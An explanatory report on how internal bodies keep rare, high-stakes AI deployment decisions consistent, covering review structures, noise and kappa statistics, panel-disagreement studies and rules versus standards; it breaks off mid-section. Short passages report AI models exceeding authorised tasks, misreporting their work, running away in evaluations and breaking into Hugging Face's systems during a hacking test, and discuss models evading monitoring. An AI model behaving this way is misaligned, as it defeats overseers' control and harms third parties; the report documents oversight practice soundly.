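# How Internal Review Bodies Keep Decisions on Rare, High-Stakes AI Deployments Consistent

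## What do these bodies decide, and what would it mean to be consistent?

An AI deployment review is how an organisation decides whether, and on what conditions, to use an AI system. Reviews are held by companies that build large AI models, before a release, as well as by companies that sell products built on those models and public agencies that buy or operate AI systems. The review body is the group or officer who approves, refuses or attaches conditions to a proposal, or who advises the person with the power to do so. Most proposals are ordinary, but a few concern systems that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or that could fire on the wrong people. A review body has little experience with these cases because it may have decided only one before, or none.

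People expect a review body to be consistent, which means treating cases alike when they are alike in the respects that matter, and being able to name the difference when it treats them differently. Courts achieve this partly because they hear thousands of cases, so a sentence far out of line with the rest stands out. A body that rarely reviews a grave case doesn't have enough similar cases for comparison, so neither its members nor outside observers can easily tell whether a decision was out of line.

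### Who decides

A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, may give the review to a standing group of its own senior staff, as OpenAI does. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each covered model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot block a decision by withholding it. The board of directors can reverse the decision, and by OpenAI's account, the board's Safety and Security Committee can act with the full board to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person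 panel, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, with authority to halt a release it finds unsafe. OpenAI kept this arrangement in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. Some details may change, since by August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

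Until early 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the final determination on a model's capabilities and safeguards. They did so under version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, and shared the determination with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects members of the board. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its public log of changes does not list who now makes the final decision on a release (Anthropic, 2026). According to the log, the trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models, and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

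A company-wide review office can receive hundreds of cases a year. Microsoft requires product teams to report "sensitive uses" of AI to its Office of Responsible AI, meaning uses that could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office reviews each proposal, drawing partly on earlier cases, and gives the team guidance or requirements specific to it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) lists more than 900 submissions since 2019, including about 300 in 2023.

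The US Department of Defense sends a much smaller class of proposals to much more senior people. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some are exempt, such as certain operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attack. The rest need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. The department publishes the procedure and its criteria, but not a list of the weapons reviewed with the outcomes and reasons, so an outsider cannot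 check whether two similar weapons received similar treatment.

Where a body only advises, either the advice or the final decision can be inconsistent. OpenAI's advisory group could give the same advice about two similar models, and the chief executive could follow it for one and overrule it for the other. The group's own record would still look consistent, so anyone assessing the organisation's consistency has to examine the decisions as well as the advice.

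The OpenAI group's advice has two parts. The group first makes a threshold decision about whether a model has reached a capability level that triggers stronger safeguards, though it may defer this decision and ask for deeper tests. If the model has reached that level, the group then judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough, and it can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose different conditions. Two panels could therefore both recommend release even if one thinks the model is not dangerous and the other thinks it is dangerous but well safeguarded.

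### External and internal deployment

External deployment makes a system available to customers or the public. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems. For example, a model might write the company's code, or an agent (a model that carries out a chain of actions with software tools) might run experiments for its researchers. An internal system reaches fewer people, but it may work inside the computers that the company uses to train and monitor its models. OpenAI gives this as a reason for requiring safeguards on large-scale internal use of models with strong hacking ability, since a model that evaded monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

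OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal and external deployment as successive stages after research. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). In internal deployment, it tests a model's alignment (roughly, whether the model does what its developers intend) and watches its behaviour closely. In external deployment, it adds protection against misuse at scale. Each move to a new stage is a separate decision with its own risks, and a model approved for internal deployment can still be rejected for external deployment.

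OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the gap between them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorised tasks and in how it reported its work to users. She added that the company wants development to be safe inside and outside its walls but sets "an extremely high bar" for what it ships. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, which carried her statement, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed whether it would keep testing the model internally, and that the company's recent incidents with runaway agents had come largely from internal evaluations, not from customers. A stricter test for customers than for staff can be reasonable, because the developer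 gives up much of its control once millions of people have access, but a consistent body needs to be able to state the reason for the difference.

High-stakes decisions are rare partly by design. OpenAI applies its framework only where a new or changed deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks its existing safeguards do not already address, and it expects most deployments to reuse earlier safeguards. Its highest level, Critical, is by definition for models that open a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". OpenAI named its first Critical model, Astra, on 1 September 2026. It judged in *Path to Astra* that the model, GPT-6.1's predecessor, could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. More will probably follow, and the count at any level can rise quickly after the first,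 because later models tend to be at least as capable. But reviewers making the first decision at each level have no earlier decision at that level to compare it with. Microsoft's hundreds of submissions a year are little help with this, because reviews of hiring tools and chatbots give little indication of how the same reviewers would treat a model that can break into a bank's computer systems.

### Four forms of consistency

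*Consistency between reviewers* means that members of a body who read the same file and write down their judgments before discussing it largely agree. *Consistency between panels* means that two panels of qualified people, given the same file and rules, reach the same outcome. A body can have one without the other. If reviewers err independently, the variance of the average of *n* reviewers' judgments is the variance of a single reviewer's judgment divided by *n*, so panels can agree well even when their members do not. Discussion weakens this effect because members influence one another, and any rule that lets one person decide weakens it too. OpenAI's advisory group has a chair who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership appoints the chair and expects the role to rotate. Two panels with the same spread of opinion could reach different outcomes just because they had different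 chairs.

*Consistency over time* means that a body would decide a case this year as it would have decided the same case last year. Turnover threatens this consistency. Members of the advisory group serve one-year terms, though OpenAI can reappoint them for continuity. Some changes over time are legitimate, because evidence improves, organisations revise their rules, and the world around a model changes. For example, OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, that its own safeguards stay stricter than the other developer's, and that it announces the change. Two identical models reviewed a year apart could then be treated differently for a reason the company had set out in advance. The same difference could also arise without such a reason,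 if the body quietly grew more lenient because its members had become used to the risk.

The remaining form is *consistency between outcome and stated reasons*. Suppose a body refuses one model because nobody has tested it with internet access, then approves another that nobody has tested with internet access. Each outcome might be defensible on other grounds, but the reason given for the refusal cannot have been the real one, or at least not the full one. This form is the easiest for a body with few cases to check because it needs no second panel or statistics, but it does need a record of the reasons for each decision. OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it also commits to writing down why it finds a model's risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding.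 A later reviewer can compare the next decision with these written reasons, which would be impossible if the body had recorded only "approved".

None of these forms of consistency guarantees a correct decision. If every reviewer relies on the same flawed test, one that underestimates what a model can do, they will agree with one another and with last year's panel, and give reasons that fit the outcome, but they will all be wrong. Following an early decision can also entrench a mistake. But when two panels give opposite answers to the same factual question, such as whether a model can build a working exploit unaided, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody ever finds out which.

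### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave this distinction a quantitative form in *Noise* (2021). Bias, in their account, is error that runs in the same direction across judgments. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. A body whose members all rate risks a point too low is biased; a body whose ratings depend on which member picked up the file is noisy. The two combine in a simple equation:

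mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Let *t* be the true risk score of a deployment, *xᵢ* the score given by reviewer *i*, and *m* the average of all the reviewers' scores. Each reviewer's error, *xᵢ* − *t*, is the sum of a shared part, *m* − *t*, and a personal part, *xᵢ* − *m*. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors over all the reviewers. The cross term vanishes because the personal parts add up to zero, so the mean squared error equals (*m* − *t*)², the square of the bias, plus the average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)², the variance of the scores. Noise is the square root of that variance, or the standard deviation of the scores. Cutting the variance by a given amount therefore lowers the mean squared error by the same amount, whether the bias is large or small.

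Noise has three components. Level noise comes from differences in general severity, as when some reviewers score everything higher than their colleagues do. Pattern noise comes from differences over particular cases, as when a reviewer with a background in computer security is alarmed by a deployment that others find routine. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who might score the same file differently when tired than when rested.

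A small example shows how the parts separate. Three reviewers score three deployments for risk on a ten-point scale.

| | Deployment 1 | Deployment 2 | Deployment 3 | Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Reviewer C | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Average for the deployment | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5.67 |

For the first deployment the scores lie −1, +1 and 0 from their average of 4, so the variance is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. For the second they lie 0, +2 and −2 from 5, which gives 2.67. The third again gives 0.67. The average variance within a case is therefore 1.33, and this is the noise squared. (Dividing by three describes these three reviewers. To estimate the noise in a larger pool from which they are a random sample, one would divide by two and get 2.)

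Level noise is the variance of the reviewers' own averages, which are 5, 7 and 5 around a grand mean of 5.67. That variance is 0.89, and the remaining 0.44 is pattern noise. B scores every deployment exactly two points above A, so subtracting two points from each of B's scores would make them match A's. C has the same average as A but puts the second deployment below the first. No fixed correction to C's scores would remove that difference, so someone would have to find out what C saw or missed in the second deployment. With only one round of scoring, some of the 0.44 may also be occasion noise, since perhaps C would have given the second deployment a 5 on another day. To separate pattern noise from occasion noise, the reviewers would have to score the same files again after forgetting their first answers.

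These modest differences in scores can change decisions when a threshold applies. Suppose any deployment that scores 5 or more needs stronger safeguards. One of the three deployments would get them if C were the only reviewer, two if A were, and all three if B were. A and C would reach different decisions even though they have the same average severity.

That calculation didn't require the true scores. This is a great practical advantage of measuring noise, because a review body may never learn them. It can't observe what harm a refused model would have done, and an approved model may cause no harm only through luck. To see the effect of bias, suppose we knew the true scores were 5, 6 and 9, each one point above the reviewers' average. The bias squared is then 1 and the mean squared error is 2.33. If every reviewer adopted the group average each time, the mean squared error would fall to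 1, and their scores would be perfectly consistent but still one point too low for every deployment.

The equation weighs an overestimate of risk as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, although wrongly approving a weapon and wrongly delaying a product do different amounts of harm. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept this limit and apply the equation only to predictive judgments, which aim at a true value. Estimating how likely a model is to help a novice make a pathogen is a predictive judgment. Deciding how much of that likelihood a company should tolerate depends on values, so there is no true answer to measure the decision against. Noise in that decision still makes outcomes depend on who happened to sit on the panel, which people may reasonably call unfair, but it can't be expressed as squared error.

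### A decision that happens once

*Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, draws much of its material from repeated work such as sentencing and insurance pricing, where many people judge many similar cases. The first Critical designation at OpenAI, by contrast, was close to a singular decision, one that its makers face only once or so rarely that there is no series of similar decisions. *Noise* extends its account to singular decisions too, on the grounds that "a singular decision is a recurrent decision that happens only once".

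An organisation that makes a decision once runs the same risk from noise on that decision as an organisation that makes it daily. Judgments vary with reviewers' temperaments, what they happen to have read last week and who speaks first at the meeting. None of these depends on how often the case comes up, so they can change a one-off decision just as they can change the hundredth in a series. Before anyone has chosen the panel, its answer is in effect one draw from all the answers that competent panels would have given, and the expected squared error of that draw is again bias squared plus noise squared. An organisation that decides only once can't see the scatter, because one panel gives one answer.

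A review body can ask what another competent panel would have decided given the same file and rules. It can partly observe the answer by having members record their judgments separately before they meet, or by having a second group read the file without knowing the outcome. OpenAI's procedure allows something similar, in that the advisory group may ask outside experts for an independent opinion on the evidence, although those experts do not return a decision of their own.

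Even then, an organisation learns less from a single case than from a series. If it had only the second deployment in the example, with its scores of 5, 7 and 3, it could see that its reviewers disagree widely. But it would need the other two columns of the table to see that B is severe about everything while C's low score is peculiar to this deployment. Without them, it would not know whether to discount B's score or question C's.

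"The same case" is also harder to define for an AI deployment review than for a sentencing judge. Much of the review happens before any panel opens the file, when people choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model in them, and which kinds of misuse to consider. A second panel that receives the finished file inherits those choices, so it will probably agree with the first more often than a second review begun from scratch would. Panels may also ask for further tests instead of deciding, so two panels that start with the same file can end up with different ones. Agreement between close colleagues is even weaker evidence of consistency, since they are likely to share assumptions that a competent outsider would question.

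A harder problem is that noise means *unwanted* variation, and somebody has to decide which variation is unwanted. If one panel would release a model because it helps people defend computer networks, and another would hold it back because it also helps people attack them, the panels may agree on every fact and differ over a trade-off that the organisation has never settled. When a body has decided many cases, its past decisions show roughly where the organisation stands on such trade-offs. A first case has no such record, so the disagreement may be a sign that leadership needs to set a policy.

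The claim in *Noise* therefore holds up as an account of where error in a one-off decision can come from, but it is much less useful as a basis for measurement. A review body with few grave cases has to find its comparisons elsewhere. It can set written criteria, which specify before a case arrives what the decision will depend on. It can also follow precedent, using an earlier decision as a reason to decide a later case the same way. Reviewers can take a base rate, which is how often similar cases turned out a certain way, from a reference class of earlier cases, often from outside the organisation. The body can keep a case log, a searchable record of past decisions with their facts, outcomes and reasons. It can also run calibration exercises, in which reviewers judge the same test cases, or questions with known answers, and compare the results.

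## How often do expert panels disagree about the same case?

Measuring how much review panels disagree requires giving the same case to several panels that do not confer. Some of the best evidence comes from research ethics committees, which decide whether studies on human participants may go ahead. Like an AI review body, an ethics committee reads a proposal, weighs its risks against its benefits, and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes.

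### One study, many ethics committees

In England, the Health Research Authority oversees 67 research ethics committees. A few times a year it runs an exercise called Shared Ethical Debate, in which it sends a real, previously reviewed application to around twenty committees and compares their minutes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises.

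In exercise 19, fifteen committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes before making a final decision, and six gave an unfavourable one. In exercise 20, twenty committees considered a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who sleep beside their parents. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one.

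In a separate test run with the authority's help, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016, *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*) submitted one protocol to twelve committees. The protocol was for WHEAT, a trial that would compare stopping and continuing milk feeds while premature babies receive blood transfusions. Nine committees eventually gave a favourable opinion and three rejected the protocol.

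Each split implies a rate of disagreement between pairs of committees. Fifteen committees make 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 possible pairs. In exercise 19, they split 9 to 6, so 9 × 6 = 54 of those pairs disagreed. Two committees drawn at random would therefore have disagreed 51% of the time.

| Exercise | Opinions | Possible pairs | Pairs that differ | Chance that two committees differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
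| Shared Ethical Debate 19 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 105 | 54 | 51% |
| Shared Ethical Debate 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 190 | 75 | 39% |
| WHEAT | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 66 | 27 | 41% |

With fifteen committees and two possible outcomes, the rate cannot exceed 53%, so the committees in exercise 19 disagreed almost as much as they could have. But each row describes a single study, and at least two of the three were likely to cause argument. The herbal medicine trial raised the question of whether a placebo comparison makes sense for alternative medicine, and Gale and colleagues deliberately built four debatable features into WHEAT. Committees would probably agree more often on routine applications.

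English committees normally invite the research team to answer questions, but they could not do so in the two Shared Ethical Debate exercises. Two-thirds of the committees in exercise 19 worried about worsening infections or side effects. The researchers had tried to address these concerns in their documents, and a short conversation might have settled them. Trace and Kolstoe think the final opinions would probably have been different if the committees had been able to talk to the researchers, and they doubt that final opinions accurately measure consistency in such exercises. The committees also knew they were taking part in an exercise, and some seem to have overcompensated by raising many points, while others raised curiously few.

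WHEAT avoided both problems. Committee members did not know that other committees had the same protocol. A researcher attended six of the meetings and was available by telephone for the other six, and the team sent standardised written replies to the committees' queries. Three committees still refused, all because the trial used opt-out consent, under which a baby joins unless the parents object. One accepted that opt-out consent could be justified in some trials, but not in this one. The other two objected to it more generally, and one of them wrote that it "is not a concept that the Committee recognises".

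Another committee initially said that the opt-out arrangement did not seem ethical, but accepted it after the researchers sent more evidence. The three refusals look like disagreements about a principle that nobody had settled for the committees, rather than about the facts of transfusion. Gale and colleagues concluded that committees needed guidance on that principle.

WHEAT tested only committees that volunteered. The authority asked 88 committees to take part, and only 27 agreed. The others gave no reasons. Committees willing to have their consistency tested may be more careful than average, in which case the true rate of disagreement would be higher than WHEAT found.

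### Same outcome, different reasons

According to Trace and Kolstoe, several earlier studies found that ethics committees are relatively consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in the reasons they give. Trace and Kolstoe used the minutes from the exercises to measure the reasons. They sorted every comment into themes, such as the explanation of the placebo or the size of the participant group, and called a theme a "top theme" if more than half the committees had raised it, though their lists also include a few that exactly half had raised. A committee's consistency score is the fraction of the themes it raised that were top themes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

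The average scores were 0.23 in exercise 19, 0.35 in exercise 20 and 0.32 in WHEAT. So roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the themes in a typical committee's minutes did not appear in most other committees' minutes. Only one of the 47 sets of minutes scored above one half. The committees in exercise 19 raised 130 different themes, only eight of which came up in more than half the meetings. The lower average in exercise 19 was statistically distinguishable from the other two, and Trace and Kolstoe attribute the difference to the contentious subject.

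Much of this variation was trivial. Thirty-seven of the themes in exercise 19 concerned updates or clarifications to the participant information sheet. Committees agreed much more on the central question, with fourteen of the fifteen commenting on the trial's objectives and outcomes. The score is also flawed, because using a ratio only partly corrects for the number of themes a committee raises, though Trace and Kolstoe say it corrects for this. With eight top themes available, a committee that raises 35 themes can score at most 8/35, or 0.23, however sensible its concerns are. A committee also lowers its score by raising a real defect that the others missed. The measure can show a review body where its reviewers focus on different things, but it would be a poor way to rank them.

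The minutes also often failed to explain the outcomes. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from them why some committees in exercise 19 refused the study while others with similar discussions gave a provisional opinion. Carreira's (2026) literature review, *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees*, describes a wider pattern of committees making demands of researchers without giving an ethical or regulatory justification.

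In AI review, panels with different concerns can also set different conditions for approval. If two panels approve the same model, but one requires closer monitoring of users and the other restricts access to vetted customers, the deployments will be quite different.

### Two committees, hundreds of papers

A single case cannot show how often panels disagree across the range of cases they usually see. For that, the best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, whose organisers have twice sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked back at the first experiment, which they had run in 2014. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They split on the remaining 43, or 25.9%. (Cortes and Lawrence print 25.0%,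 which does not match their own table.)

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with many more papers. They randomly divided the reviewers of each duplicated paper into two committees and did not tell them about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the rate is 203 out of 764, or 26.6%.

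The committees disagreed more often about acceptances, the less common verdict. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, but when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time. In AI review, the less common verdict may well be refusal. A body that approves nearly everything could agree with a second panel on most cases even if that panel would have reversed half its refusals.

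The two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though the members of each committee were unanimous. A review body's unanimous vote therefore doesn't guarantee that another panel would agree, and it is less reassuring if the members talked before voting.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the senior reviewers on the split papers what had happened, and received answers about 99 of the 203. The reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The remedy depends on why the panels disagreed. If a case is truly borderline, either outcome may be tolerable. But if one panel has missed a flaw in a safety test, the organisation needs to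 know about the flaw, and averaging the two panels' opinions would not be enough.

Surprisingly little of the spread in 2014 came from some reviewers being generally harsher or more lenient than others. Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to divide the variance of reviewers' scores into 1.28 for quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for differences in reviewers' general severity, and 1.27 for opinions about a paper that other reviewers did not share. Correcting for severity, as the conference did, therefore leaves most of the disagreement in place.

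### How much agreement is luck?

In 2021 the NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers. Two committees accepting 22.7% of papers at random would have agreed about 65% of the time, because both would have rejected most papers.

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to allow for this. Let *pₒ* be the proportion of cases on which two panels agree, and *pₑ* the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one approves. Then

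κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Kappa is 1 when the panels always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two panels, A and B, each judge the same 20 test cases.

| | B approves | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| A refuses | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The panels agree on 12 + 3 = 15 cases, so *pₒ* is 75%. Panel A approves 75% of the cases and panel B approves 70%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would approve 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the time and both would refuse 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the time, so *pₑ* is 60%. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, which means the panels' agreement beyond chance is a little more than a third of the maximum possible.

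The 2021 NeurIPS figures give a kappa of about 0.35, which Beygelzimer and colleagues express as a 35% improvement over the random baseline. They calculate a 31% improvement for 2014.

Correcting for chance matters most when one outcome is rare, as in the 2021 ethics flags. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review over concerns such as discrimination, privacy or harmful applications. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Taking the 882 duplicated papers as the total, the committees agreed on 843 of them, or 95.6%. Almost all of that agreement consists of papers that neither committee flagged, and chance alone would produce 95.0% agreement, so kappa is about 0.11. A manager who saw only the 95.6% would think the process was working well, even though most papers flagged by one committee were not flagged by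 the other.

Kappa doesn't account for which mistake would do more harm. It is also unstable when there are few cases. If panel B had approved one of the three cases that only A approved, kappa in the example would have risen from 0.375 to 0.47. And it can't be calculated for a single application such as WHEAT, because estimating chance agreement requires a record of how the panels decide across different cases. The 41% disagreement over WHEAT and the 23% at NeurIPS don't show which kind of committee disagrees more, because the first figure comes from one difficult case and the second is an average over hundreds of cases, many of which were easy to reject.

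### Single reviewers, human and AI

Some decisions effectively depend on one person, even in organisations that have a panel. The best-known measurement of how much such decisions vary from person to person is a test at an insurance company that Daniel Kahneman, co-author of *Noise*, called a noise audit. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* dates the test to 2015 and reports that 48 underwriters took part. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman explained that the company wrote realistic cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and had each underwriter put a dollar value on them.

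The audit measured disagreement by picking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. If one quoted $8,000 and the other $14,000, the difference would be $6,000 and the average $11,000, so their premiums would differ by 55%. *How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, reports that the median difference was 55% for the underwriters and 43% for the company's claims adjusters. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

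This audit concerned individuals who set prices, so it provides little evidence about how often two panels would reach different yes-or-no decisions. It is more useful to a review body as evidence that managers can badly underestimate how much their own experts differ. An underwriter quotes a price, the customer accepts or goes elsewhere, and nobody finds out what another underwriter would have charged.

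AI models can now act as reviewers too, and it is easy to have a model review the same file more than once. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of scientific research by AI agents. Scientists set the conditions that each AI-written paper had to meet, and a model graded the papers against a detailed checklist. To test the graders, the researchers had two models each grade 52 of the papers four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

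These figures measure how often one model gives the same answer when it reads the same file with the same instructions. They don't show whether two different models, or a model and a human panel, would agree. Requiring four identical answers is also a stricter test than comparing the decisions of two committees. On the narrower question of whether a paper passed the integrity check, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer in all four runs for 69.2% of papers. When four yes-or-no answers split three to one, half of the pairs differ, and when they split two to two, two-thirds differ. Two runs drawn at random would therefore have disagreed on between 15% and 21% of papers. GPT-6-Astra was unanimous for 86.5% of papers, which gives a range of 7% to 9%.

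Chance agreement also affects these results. GPT-6-Astra was unanimous on whether each paper passed both the integrity and completeness checks, but, as Lee and colleagues note, only because it never found that a paper passed both.

Their results also show how a strict rule can magnify small inconsistencies. Claude Opus 5.5 repeated its answers to individual checklist questions more reliably than GPT-6-Astra did (92.7% against 87.6% on the integrity questions), yet its overall decisions were less stable. A paper had to pass every question in a check, so one changed answer could reverse the result. A review body that requires a deployment to meet every condition would face the same problem, whether its reviewers were people or models.

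### Why waiting does not reveal inconsistency

Some organisations discover their inconsistency by accident. *Noise*, an article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (not the later book of the same title), describes a financial services firm whose longtime customer mistakenly sent the same application to two of its offices. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor. An AI review body is unlikely to discover its inconsistency this way, because it has only one panel, which reviews each case once.

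Suppose a company sets up a second panel and has both panels judge every high-stakes case independently. If the panels would disagree on a proportion *d* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* cases is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With *d* at 20%, the chance of five matching decisions in five cases is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, and a company that saw them could easily conclude that its panels were consistent. It would need 14 cases to bring the chance of seeing no disagreement below 5%.

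| How often the panels really differ | Chance that five cases show no difference | Cases needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 41%, as in WHEAT | 7% | 6 |

At two grave cases a year, the company would need seven years to collect 14 cases, and by then the models, the rules and most of the panel members would have changed. Even then, it would have learned only that some inconsistency exists. If the panels differ on one of the first five cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of disagreement runs from about 1% to 72%.

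A company can learn about a particular case faster by adding reviewers. If a quarter of competent panels would refuse a deployment, as a quarter refused WHEAT, two panels would agree with each other 62.5% of the time. Five panels would all agree only 24% of the time, so they would usually reveal the disagreement. The Shared Ethical Debate uses this approach, measuring disagreement about one application by giving it to many committees at once. Few companies could assemble five full panels, but many could ask five qualified people to write down a decision separately.

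### What carries over to AI deployment review

None of these studies gave the same AI deployment file to two review bodies, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often such bodies disagree. An English ethics committee considers about six studies in a four-hour meeting, whereas a developer's advisory group can spend far longer on one model and ask for new tests. The extra time and testing should reduce disagreements caused by haste or missing information, but close colleagues may share assumptions that hide other disagreements.

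On the other hand, ethics committees have decades of practice, a national template with ten areas to consider, and a steady supply of similar studies. Rosenfeld (2020), writing about their American equivalent in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, notes that consistency can be judged only against similar research, and that committees increasingly face studies for which little exists. This problem is greater for frontier AI reviews. Rosenfeld also argues that variation between decisions can be a sign of good judgment if it follows from a difference in the facts and the committee explains it well.

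The kinds of disagreement transfer to AI deployment reviews better than the rates do. Borderline cases, missed flaws and unsettled questions of principle all divided experienced committees, even when the members were conscientious and had the same documents. There is no obvious reason why they would not divide reviewers of AI deployments too.

The NeurIPS ethics flags are the closest in subject to AI review. Flagging only determined which papers would receive an ethics review, and Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the poor overlap to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag. AI companies have a similar screening stage. Microsoft's product teams report sensitive uses, and OpenAI works out which deployments its framework covers. If two teams interpret the screening rules differently, one of two similar systems may go to the review body while the other goes straight to users. Comparing the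 body's own decisions would not reveal this inconsistency, because its records would include only one of the systems.

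## How much can written criteria settle before a case arrives?

An organisation can write its criteria as rules or as standards. A rule specifies the result that follows from a particular fact. OpenAI, for example, holds that frontier models should train with no live internet access, so a reviewer who finds a live connection in a training run can tell that the criterion is not met without further judgement. A standard requires someone to judge whether the case has a certain quality. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is a standard, because two careful reviewers could know everything about the safeguards and still disagree about whether they are sufficient.

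In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow treated the difference between the two as mainly one of timing. Whoever writes a rule works out in advance how to decide every case it will cover, while whoever writes a standard leaves that work to the people who decide each case. Rules therefore tend to take less work overall than standards when cases are frequent, and more when cases are rare. This is a problem for AI review bodies because their most serious cases are also their rarest. A rule seems least worth writing for these cases, yet they are also the ones where nobody would notice that a standard was producing inconsistent decisions. Still, a rule may be worth writing even for a case that comes up only once if the possible harm is large enough.

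### What rules do to noise and error

A clear rule removes most of the inconsistency between reviewers, because those who agree on the facts have to reach the same result. But if the rule doesn't fit the case, they will all make the same mistake.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that when reviewers score risk by a rule, their mean squared error is 0.25 in cases the rule's authors foresaw and 9 in cases they did not. When the same reviewers use a standard, the error is 2 in both kinds of case, most of it noise. If a share *p* of cases is unforeseen, the average error under the rule is

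0.25 × (1 − *p*) + 9 × *p* = 0.25 + 8.75*p*

This equals 2 when *p* is 0.2, so the rule does better when fewer than one case in five is unforeseen. A company reviewing its first model at a new capability level should probably expect a higher proportion of unforeseen cases than that.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models had a gap of this kind. Until the summer of 2026, the company concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large reinforcement-learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards), which it considered the riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not monitor every run in which a model used software tools. Then in July, agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement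 learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The new rule covers more than the old one and is as easy to apply, but OpenAI wrote it in response to the July break-in.

### How much OpenAI's thresholds settle

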